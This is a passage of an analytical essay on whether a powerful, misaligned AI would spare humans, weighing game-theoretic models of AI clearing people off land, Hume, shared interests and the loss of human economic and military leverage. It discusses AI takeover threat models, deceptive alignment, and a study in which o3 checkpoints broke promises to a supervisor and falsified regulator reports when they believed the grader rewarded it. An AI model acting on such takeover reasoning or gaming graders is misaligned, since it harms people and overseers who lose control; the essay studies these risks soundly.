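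Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more than patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could live indefinitely would still have the short horizon of an insecure king if it expected its developer to retrain it in six months or a rival to overrun it. Patience is more plausible in an AI that has already beaten all its rivals. Some safety researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, in the hope that these will be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if such a system became powerful anyway, it would have the incentives of a roving bandit.

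In the last game, the AI can take from humans only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson takes his solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages. They controlled the supply of guns and could rob a village and escape to the coast. The villagers responded by keeping little in stock and demanding payment in advance, often in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which they soon used up. A caravan could not steal ivory that nobody had collected yet. Once it had paid, it also had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

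In Thompson's version, humans first decide whether to make a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they make a lot, the AI steals it. If they make only enough for themselves, the AI can either pay in advance for zinc worth E later, or ignore humans and earn I from something else. An AI that discounts the later zinc by a factor of β pays if β ≥ I/E. For example, if the zinc is worth 60 and the alternative 30, it pays if β is at least 0.5. A less patient AI leaves humans alone at subsistence.

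Thompson's own payoffs do not support his claim that humans fare worse with each step. Humans get their highest payoff when they trade on credit, and they never get it from an AI that taxes them. They do so well on credit because Thompson lets them withhold their work in that case, whereas they have no choices under the monopolist. An AI that could force people to work would not need to pay them in advance.

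Leeson's evidence suggests that credit protected villages well against caravans that wanted ivory, rubber or wax, but poorly against those that wanted slaves. A village could delay collecting goods until it had been paid, but its people were already there to be taken. Credit of this kind seldom appears in records from the first half of the century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, and often appears in later ones. However, Leeson relies mainly on about 20 European travellers from the later period, so the lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence. Villages that held their wealth in slaves and livestock had to rely instead on charging peaceful caravans a tribute, which helped make up for what violent ones took.

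Land and sunlight are more like livestock than like uncollected ivory, since humans cannot withhold them by refusing to work. Even the zinc may be less secure than it looks, because a superintelligence could presumably mine it for itself, whereas the caravans relied on villagers to collect the ivory.

Thompson concludes from the four games that the worst outcome requires more than a powerful, misaligned AI. The AI must also be short-sighted, and humans must have no credible way to punish it and no rival to flee to. This result would strongly support the objection about powerless people, because it gives a reason to expect safety that does not depend on the strong being human.

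Few people have replied to it in print. Cowen drew attention to an earlier version in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025). He welcomed it as a contribution to a literature that hardly exists yet, and told readers they "may or may not agree".

### When the land is worth more than the people

Across the four games, the AI's options are to buy from humans, rob them, tax them or ignore them. It can never remove them and put their land to another use. But a rancher protects his herd only while cattle are the best use of the ranch. If he could earn more by covering the land with solar panels, he would sell the herd.

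Thompson does not consider this option, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the AI can clear people away, seize everything they have, worth S, and then earn R a year from their land and energy. Clearing them is worth S + δR/(1 − δ), so the AI spares them only if

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δR.

This is Thompson's condition with R in place of s. He assumes that s is smaller than T, but nothing guarantees that R is. With S = 100 and T = 40 as before, the AI's options have these total values:

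| Discount factor | Tax people at 40 a year | Clear them, then earn 10 a year | Clear them, then earn 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,050 |

A patient AI spares people when R is 10, as Thompson would predict, but even the most patient AI clears them when R is 50. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the one-off gain from seizing people's goods hardly matters, and the AI just compares T with R. At δ = 0.99, it spares people only if R is below about 39.4.

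Patience can even make things worse, because it can make an expensive war worthwhile. Clearing people away would probably involve a war or at least some sabotage, and that cost might deter the AI. With R at 50, an AI with a discount factor of two thirds would hold back if the war cost it 80. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, would hold back only if the war cost at least 1,050, which is more than 26 years of taxes.

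R is also likely to grow, because technology lets the AI do more with a hectare of land, while the tax it collects is limited by what humans can produce. If R began at 10 and grew by 5% a year while T stayed at 40, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would spare people for about 28 years and then clear them off the land. So even decades of mild rule would not show that people were safe.

The AI could also keep people only where they yielded more than the land would without them, and remove them everywhere else. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they evicted tenants to make room for sheep, which brought in higher rents. Many of those tenants moved to the coast or emigrated, but people under a monopolist would have nowhere to go.

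Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to support their guards. An encompassing interest depends on a surplus, so without one the strong have no stake in the weak. They may leave the weak in peace, or they may try to take their hunting grounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth alone merely because it was rich. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170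 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would still want a reason to pay. The formula gives the same result because it depends on how R compares with T, not on the AI's total wealth. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might spare them the sunlight, but that protection would come from its values rather than its self-interest.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the fate of humanity under an indifferent AI and reaches the opposite conclusion from Thompson. In its model, the AI diverts all energy and materials to its own goal, leaving people without what they need to live, so their chance of survival is zero. This in effect assumes that people are never worth more to the AI than the resources they use, while Thompson assumes that they always are. Neither assumption follows from the AI being powerful or misaligned.

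The answer could also change over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that evolve alongside people and may come to depend on them less. Natural selection may then favour AI that still does some things that benefit humans, but too few to prevent human decline. In the model, a shrinking human population makes it harder for AI to reproduce and recover from shocks, so AI becomes scarcer and does less harm. But this effect lasts only as long as AI still needs people. Thompson's result has the same limit, as the labour reply implies.

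### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Thompson offers a reason to think that the need will last. He suggests in a footnote that even if a superintelligence were better than humans at making zinc, its computing power might be better spent on designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems. It would then do best to leave the zinc to humans. He is applying *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

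Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries both gain from trade, although one is faster at making both goods. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50 if they do not trade. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

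Comparative advantage establishes that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side would earn enough to live on. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, it determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. Suppose a machine can do a day's human work for one cent. An employer who cares only about the work won't pay a human more than that, whatever food costs. If a day's food costs a dollar, a worker would need at least a hundred days' wages to eat for one day. Employers would still gain by hiring people at half a cent a day, so comparative advantage would still hold even if the workers starved.

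Defenders of the principle can reply that the machine's day may cost much more than a cent, because the cost includes whatever the machine could have earned doing something else. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiology, where the computing power an AI would use on one task that depends heavily on context could diagnose thousands of other scans. If computing power stays scarce and has very valuable uses, humans could earn good wages doing the work that machines have no capacity left for. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so their productivity could rise as the number of AI workers grows.

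This is a good argument against assuming that wages must collapse. But whatever makes computing power valuable also makes energy valuable, and people need energy and land to grow food, so the scarcity that raises wages could also raise food prices. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes a defender of the optimistic view who accepts that the owners of AI might bid up energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's energy use or taxing its owners. That is reasonable while governments can still control AI, but in Thompson's harder games no government can. Kulveit and colleagues cite 2018 work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who add that people priced out in this way might also be too weak to defend their property.

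The textbook principle also assumes that the weaker party can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by changing the economist David Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, so that the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He still has reason to give each country the work that suits it best, but he alone decides what the Portuguese get in return. People who do not work may die, whereas a country that does not trade in Ricardo's example has to provide for itself.

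People trapped under a superintelligence would be in the same position as the conquered Portuguese. Comparative advantage would give the AI a reason to assign them suitable work while it kept them, but no reason to keep them if their land was worth more to it than their work. Yudkowsky makes this point about the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

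### Paying a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them as a side effect of its work, for example by polluting their air. He proposes that humans pay it to do less harm. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that people who suffer from a factory's smoke can pay the owner to reduce it, and that both sides gain if clean air is worth more to them than the smoke is to him. Thompson thinks this could work even for very large harms, because the more people stand to lose, the more reason they have to find a way to pay.

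People may have a strong reason to pay for something and still be unable to. An AI that uses land worth 50 a year to it will not give the land up for less, and people who can produce only 40 a year above their own needs cannot offer enough, even if they will die without the land. The proposal also assumes that humans have something the AI wants, but the AI in question, by definition, does not rely on human inputs. If humans did own something it wanted, it could take it.

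Offering the AI something in return for not harming people is more promising where it could avoid the harm with little sacrifice. If it could build its reactors on either of two islands and only one had people on it, a very small favour might be enough to make it choose the empty one. Humans might be able to offer knowledge that the AI lacked or, if they could still damage its machines, a promise not to.

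Even then, someone would have to hold the AI to the bargain. Thompson says a deal requires the costs of defining and enforcing its terms to be low enough, but he is discussing an AI that no court can punish. Humans could pay in instalments and stop if the AI broke its word, which would work as long as it wanted the next instalment. But paying would also show the AI that threats bring in money, so it might start to threaten harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause.

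## The reply that today's powerful share the interests of the weak

A ruler who cares only about revenue has no reason to spare people once their land is worth more to him without them. Human rulers have other reasons to spare people, because they are human themselves and want company and care about their relatives. A king who cleared his whole country for sheep would lose all human company and evict members of his own family.

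According to the shared-interest reply, the weak are safe today because the powerful need the same things to survive, care about some of the weak, want broadly the same kind of world, and may one day be weak themselves. A misaligned AI might have only some of these ties to the weak.

### Common needs

People at the top of a society depend on the same air, rain and farmland as people at the bottom, so they try to avoid disasters that would kill everyone. A general who poisoned his country's air, for example, would have to breathe it too. The weak benefit from this even if nobody cares about them.

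Common needs protect humanity as a whole better than they protect any particular person. They give every human ruler a reason to avoid a disaster that nobody could escape. But a mine owner who lives in a distant city can let his mine poison a village's river, because he does not drink from it. Needing the same things can also make people rivals, as when two villages share one river in a dry year. So common needs do little to explain why the schoolteacher in Lyon is safe from robbery.

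A misaligned AI would share a few of these needs. It would depend on electricity and working computers, so it would have its own reasons to prevent a nuclear war, but it would not need food or breathable air. This difference matters most for disasters that kill people but leave machines intact, such as an engineered pandemic. A human who released an incurable virus would risk dying of it, whereas an AI would lose only the work it still needed people to do.

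### Sympathy and kinship

Powerful people have relatives, friends and old teachers among the weak, and many also feel for strangers. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume considers what would happen to those who had only this sympathy to protect them. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans who are too weak in body and mind to resist or to make humans feel their resentment, however badly humans provoke them.

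Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises, which he thinks exist only because they are useful. Nobody owns the air, since there is plenty for everyone. After a shipwreck, survivors take whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before. Rules against robbing the weak creatures would also be useless to humans, because humans would never suffer for robbing them.

Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind humans to give the creatures "gentle usage", but that humans would owe them no justice. The creatures would own nothing and could keep their possessions only while humans allowed it. Human compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on what humans did to them. The creatures would also understand their position, and *Hume on Resentment* points out that rational creatures can obey and give up their possessions but can also resent being inferior.

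Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. Someone can reject Hume's view that the creatures have no claim to justice and still accept his prediction of how they would live. Humans who had lost control of the future would be in much the same position as those creatures. Unless AI systems had some reason of their own to follow the law in dealing with humans, as Hanson hopes, humans would have to rely on AI systems treating them gently.

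Hume gives a reason not to rely on it. He writes that Europeans imagined themselves to be in this position towards native Americans, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He adds that many nations barred women from owning property. Men acting together were strong enough to keep women in this state, but Hume thinks women could usually "break the confederacy" by charming individual men. Women probably fared better because nearly every man had close ties to some women, while most Europeans had none to native Americans.

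An AI would have no human relatives, but it might still have some kind of sympathy. In an essay on how to treat beings with different values, Carlsmith describes "niceness" as giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens. Fridman agreed that he would not slaughter them all to escape, even if he could. Yudkowsky thinks this restraint is unique to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default "in any way we'd like".

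Carlsmith replies "maybe so" and leaves the question open. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores how to give future AI systems motives modelled on human social instincts, but describes writing code that would produce good motives as an unsolved problem.

### A world that humans can live in

Even a selfish tyrant wants things that only other people can provide, such as service, admiration and good meals. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2024) use a similar idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that an AI trained only to imitate humans would be very unlikely to wipe them out. Hardly any human who gained total control of the world would accept human extinction, so an AI that did would be imitating humans very badly.

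In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper, Vasco Grilo adds that a human who endorsed extinction would endorse the deaths of his own family and friends. People also want power partly so that others will praise them, and after extinction nobody would be left to praise them.

Cohen and Hutter also point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, but Barnett replied that this was because nobody could, not because nobody wanted to. He thought at least one in ten people would probably take $10 trillion without others' broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Yet he was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want human extinction. If he is right, human-like values protect people fairly well against extinction but poorly against tyranny.

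A misaligned AI might have no use for a world with people in it, but strange values do not always make someone dangerous. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on making paperclips and pose no danger to their neighbours. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible has a recognisably human aim, but with enough power he might want to replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

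So the safety of the weak depends both on what the strong would do with spare resources and on whether they will let others keep their lives and property. An AI that wanted only paperclips and had no such restraint would have no reason to keep the Earth cool enough for people.

### Changing places

People with power have some reason to support courts and hospitals that they do not need yet. A minister who abolishes fair trials may need a fair trial after the next election. Rich parents may have poor grandchildren, and nearly everyone who lives long enough becomes frail. This reason is much weaker for people who cannot imagine losing their position. White slave-owners in Virginia did not expect to become slaves, and they supported laws that gave slaves hardly any protection.

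A misaligned AI will never become a frail human, but it might become weaker than other AIs, since developers keep replacing their models and a newer model might be able to overpower it. An AI that expected this would have some reason to want the strong to spare the weak. But it would act on that reason only if it thought its successors would follow its example, and humans would benefit only if that example included sparing humans.

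An AI that had beaten all its rivals, and had no plans to build a stronger one, would not have this reason. Its security might make it patient enough to tax people instead of robbing them, but would also remove any fear of ending up in their position.

### AI systems as descendants

Hanson rejects the sharp contrast between human rulers and AI systems. He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an alien group. In a passage that Grilo quotes, he calls AI systems our descendants. People expect their biological descendants to become more powerful than them, to have different values and to win any conflicts with them. Hardly anyone minds this, and Hanson thinks people should be just as tolerant of AI.

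Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AI systems are no more likely than future humans to do or have any of these.
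3. So the greater fear of AI is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but points out that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people, his neighbours are not bigots for wanting to keep him out of power. The argument therefore depends on step 2.

Hanson defends that step partly by arguing that AI systems will be quite like humans. In his view, they will have to fill roles designed for humans, and laws and social pressure will restrain them as they do people. Carlsmith thinks this is not well enough supported. He argues that an AI can fit into the human economy without sharing human values, much as a spy can be an excellent accountant. He also doubts that the incentives that now deter people from murder would still restrain AI systems that held most of the hard power.

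Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than people expect. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition, chance and economic change contributed more to this than better reasoning did. Carlsmith is less sure, because someone who explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong might have persuaded him, and Aristotle would then have been glad that he had not prevented its abolition. But if Hanson is right, later generations may have values that would horrify us however long we thought about them. Carlsmith replies that this would be a reason to try harder to influence the values of future humans, and that AI would be no less worrying.

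Changes in values between generations also matter much less for whether people alive today survive than for how good the distant future will be. Our great-grandchildren may adopt a religion we would hate, but they will still need farms, and most will have grown up loving some older people.

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay defends another part of Hanson's view, that AI systems may not see themselves as a group. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. If the same is true of AI systems, future conflicts may have humans and AI systems on both sides. That would make a united attack on humanity less likely, although the AI systems on both sides still wouldn't share humans' need for breathable air.

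### The generation born after 1960

Grilo gives an example of one group taking over from another without harming it. In the same forum discussion, Barnett had said that humans would probably become a shrinking part of the world and that AI might one day threaten them, as industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. Grilo replied that people born after 1960 control a growing share of the world's resources, but he would not call them a great risk to people born before 1960. He would call AI a great risk only if humans were likely to suffer much more than usual while losing control.

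Barnett answered that younger people do pose some risk to their elders. They could vote to cut spending on medical care, which could cause early deaths, or to tax accumulated wealth, most of which belongs to older people. He thought such things had happened many times. He also said he was worried about AI only in the long term, so he and Grilo may have disagreed less than it seemed.

The comparison shows that a group can lose most of its share of resources without serious harm. But all four ties connect the two generations. A woman born in 1965 drinks the same water as her parents, probably loves them, wants to live in much the same sort of country, and knows that she will be old herself. Her parents' safety is therefore what we would expect if the shared-interest reply were right. A counterexample would be a group that took over without any of these ties and still left the weaker group unharmed.

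### How close AI values might come to ours

Grace argues that AI values only need to fall within the range of human values. If so, their safety depends on the distance, which she calls d, between the values that developers aim for and the values that training produces. She suspects that d could be very small, because AI learns other complicated things well from examples, and more data should make it smaller still.

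Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's values left out boredom, for instance, the AI might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose isn't a normal face either, yet AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She thinks people omit boredom when they try to write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

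Her main reservation is that training could produce an AI that has quite different goals but pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. In that case, d could be almost any size.

In another essay, Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Two standards that agree in ordinary cases can disagree when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. For example, exam marks are a fair guide to what pupils understand, but a pupil who cares only about marks may steal the exam paper. Similarly, an AI whose values matched ours in everyday cases might do something terrible once it could rearrange the whole world.

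But this argument also applies to humans. Carlsmith compares utilitarians who want to maximise happiness with those who want only to minimise suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second would empty it of life. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, which AI systems lack, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough to solve the problem.

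So either small differences in values are less dangerous than the argument implies, or most humans would also be dangerous with unlimited power. In the second case, the weak are safe today more because nobody has that much power than because the powerful share their values.

### What training instils

Grace's argument works best for AI that learns its values from human examples, and current models learn a great deal from human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to imitate many people and fictional characters by predicting what they will say next, and that later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant.

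This would explain why Claude models sometimes refer to "our ancestors", and why one that was running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. As further evidence, researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that are strong when a model reads about flattering or secretive humans, and artificially adding those patterns makes the assistant flattering or secretive. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories about human characters can take on the characters' traits, even though the stories give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like.

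An AI that resembled a human character might well have something like sympathy, and might want a world with people in it. It still would not need food or have children, even if it had learned to talk like a devoted father. The character it resembled could also be a murderer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may have values that nobody intended.

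Later training also seems to make models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models consistently matched human behaviour less well after this training, with a larger drop in newer models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose goals differently from people, and that telling them to act like human participants made little difference. These studies are only indirect evidence, since a model could choose unusual goals in an experiment and still care whether people live.

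More direct evidence comes from a study of *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cohen and Hutter exclude AI agents trained this way from their reassurance, because the training aims to make them as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training teaches models to satisfy the grader instead of the people they are supposed to help.

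The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

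| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. They also found that, on harmless matters of coding style, models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and of OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents described a conflict only between users and leadership, the results changed much less. The trend was weaker and less certain on some of the coding tests. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

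Even so, the late version's honesty was more like Hume's justice than what he called humanity. The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well, and mostly broke it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which pleases graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal. Humans who had lost control of the future would be graders who could no longer affect the model's goal.

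An AI's desire for high scores might take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying such desires so that AI systems have less to gain from disempowering their developers. The developers would withhold rewards from any AI they caught acting dangerously. This could work while humans controlled the rewards, but an AI that had taken control could give itself any score it liked. It might then leave people alone, or it might want to remove anyone who could lower its score.

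Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but he thinks developers do not need to build one. If they manage to avoid this, humans could be safe without sharing any interests with AI. Carlsmith finds this most reassuring for AI systems of intermediate capability, but the loss-of-control argument is mainly about AI that is much more capable than humans.

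## The reply that today's powerful need people's work

A president who despised his citizens would still need some of them to run the power stations, pay taxes and guard his palace. According to the labour reply, such needs do much to keep the weak safe today, but those needs will fade once AI systems can do the work.

The reply doesn't depend on AI systems having strange or hostile goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could end up powerless even if every AI system did what its operator wanted. Obedient AI systems would still let a company manage without staff and a government manage without most of its taxpayers.

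### Votes, purchases and being needed

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
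3. If the systems came to rely less on people, people would have less influence of both kinds.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems would be better at collecting those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. For example, a rich industry can pay for lobbying and win laws that make it richer.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events. In the worst case, they will be unable to feed themselves.

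The paper calls the deliberate acts *explicit* influence and the effect of being needed *implicit* influence. A nurse has explicit influence when she votes for a party that promises better hospitals. She has implicit influence all the time, because hospitals cannot open without nurses and so have to pay them enough to live on and give them time to sleep. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

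In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP, measured by income, for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, measured by spending. These figures suggest that the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Wages fund much of what consumers buy, and firms decide what to make based on those purchases. If AI systems did the work and the wages stopped, firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

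*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI changes the incentives of governments and companies, argues that firms' need for customers would not prevent this, because firms could sell to governments, very rich people and each other. For example, a mine could sell ore to a robot factory that sells robots to the mine. A rich owner might also want to settle Mars, which would create work for many factories without providing for many people.

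### Wages

As AI improves, wages could rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph of this pattern, inspired by simulations by Korinek and a co-author.

For example, suppose one product takes 100 tasks to make. A country has 100 workers, who can each do one task a day. It also has enough machines to do 450 tasks a day, but only of the kinds machines can do.

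| Share of tasks that only people can do | Products made per day | Workers left to compete with machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 45 |

In the first three rows, the shortage of people limits production. Employers compete for workers, so wages can rise along with output. In the last row, people and machines together can do 550 tasks a day, enough for 5.5 products, but only 55 of those tasks require a person. The other 45 workers have to compete with machines. Employers can replace anyone who asks for more with one of these 45, so everybody's wage falls to roughly what a machine costs for the same task.

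Wages could also recover if machines never learned the last 10% of tasks, because people would become scarce again once the country had enough machines to do more than 900 tasks a day. Drago and Laine mention a simulation with a similar recovery. So a small amount of work that machines never learn to do might protect wages in the long run. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually compete with people in nearly all cognitive work.

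David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, doubts that even the remaining profitable work would go to people. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he accepted that comparative advantage always leaves some trade that would benefit both sides, but said the gain may be smaller than the trouble of hiring someone. Nobody wants to employ twelve-year-olds, he said, even at a dollar an hour. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that used a human surgeon would look as irresponsible as one that let a surgeon's child operate.

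Duvenaud also points out that wages work as insurance. At present, someone who loses all her savings can usually get a job and start again. If nobody would pay for her work, one bad investment or one fraud could ruin her for good.

### Taxes

Governments collect more tax when they educate people, because education raises earnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that schooling one year group costs €1 billion and raises its lifetime earnings by €5 billion. At a tax rate of 40%, the government gets back €2 billion, twice what it spent. If competition from AI cut the gain in earnings to €1 billion, the government would get back only €400 million. It might still run the schools, but it would need a reason other than revenue.

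Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil does not raise its revenue by teaching its citizens to read. Drago and Laine expect governments to depend similarly on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the corporate tax share to approach those levels.

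They expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. Oil states also still need people to move the oil, staff the ministries and guard the ruler, and AI could eventually do all those jobs.

Norway is an awkward case for Drago and Laine, because it gets part of its income from oil and treats its citizens very well. They answer that it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. That seems right, but it means that where a government gets its money does not alone determine how it behaves. Governments also pay for things that bring in no revenue, such as care for the dying.

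Duvenaud applies the point about revenue to personal freedom as well as public spending. He told 80,000 Hours that Canadian governments ended their COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because they needed people at work. In 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods to prevent forest fires but let industrial work there continue. He thinks governments are always tempted to restrict movement for health or safety, and that the needs of the economy hold them back. But governments also faced voters who hated lockdowns. And New Brunswick's exception was for profitable activity, so a company that used only robots might have received it too.

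### Soldiers, police and officials

A ruler cannot arrest a million protesters by himself, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which his dependence on soldiers and police protects everyone else. These forces may overthrow him, or stand aside while others do, if he harms the communities they come from. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders. Civil servants have some of the same power, because they decide how strictly to apply a rule and can be slow to carry out a cruel one.

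Machines that did these jobs would remove both protections. They would also make revolt harder, since a government could use them to watch everyone and break up a protest before it grew.

Duvenaud applies the same reasoning to coups. If someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people who know soldiers can call them and ask whether it is true. The plotter's hardest task is to persuade enough commanders to go along with him. If the army consisted of robots, he would only need the administrator's password, and outsiders could not easily tell who was in charge.

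AI soldiers might also refuse orders if their makers trained them never to fire on a crowd, but whoever could retrain them could remove the refusal. A human soldier's reluctance comes partly from having relatives who might be in the crowd, and a general cannot change that. Kulveit and colleagues list obedience among the reasons governments will want AI officials, because as long as the government can control them, they will not defy it out of personal conviction.

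Of the three kinds of need, the need for soldiers probably protects the most people, because it also protects those whose own work has no economic value. A country could automate its offices and factories and still be fairly safe for the unemployed, as long as it depended on an army that included their relatives. It would be much less safe for a minority from which the army did not recruit, and soldiers have often fired on such people when ordered to.

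Culture also depends on people. An ideology that kills its followers soon has nobody to spread it. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both sex and violence and no longer exists. AI systems that wrote and argued among themselves could keep a deadly ideology alive without human followers. The AI researcher Tom Davidson has replied that people will still decide what culture gets made as long as they do most of the spending. If so, the danger from culture comes only after people have lost their income.

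### What automation could do to democracy

Garfinkel uses the same changes to predict what will happen to democracy. He starts from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites share power when they fear a revolt and do not much fear what voters would do.

Industrialisation made elites more willing to extend the vote, because it reduced what they could lose to voters and made workers more able to revolt. A landed aristocrat could expect voters to divide up his estate, but dividing a car factory among thousands of people would probably stop it making cars. Factory owners also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools. Workers had also moved to cities, where they could easily form crowds, and governments had begun to arm them in mass armies.

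Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse this. Strikes and refusals to join the army would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, many of whom would live on welfare payments. Inequality would be greater and would have little to do with merit, so these voters might demand a large part of the elite's wealth. They could take it without disrupting production, which would not depend on them or on the owners.

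Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe how governments would lose their reasons to share power. Garfinkel argues that elites would also gain reasons to take it back.

Garfinkel would bet on a decline of democracy even without this theory, because democracy has been common for only about 200 of the 5,000 years in which states have existed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has counted how many two-century trends eventually reversed, as the rise of democracy in ancient Greece did, and how many continued for thousands of years. When a reader raised this, he agreed that a database of such trends would help.

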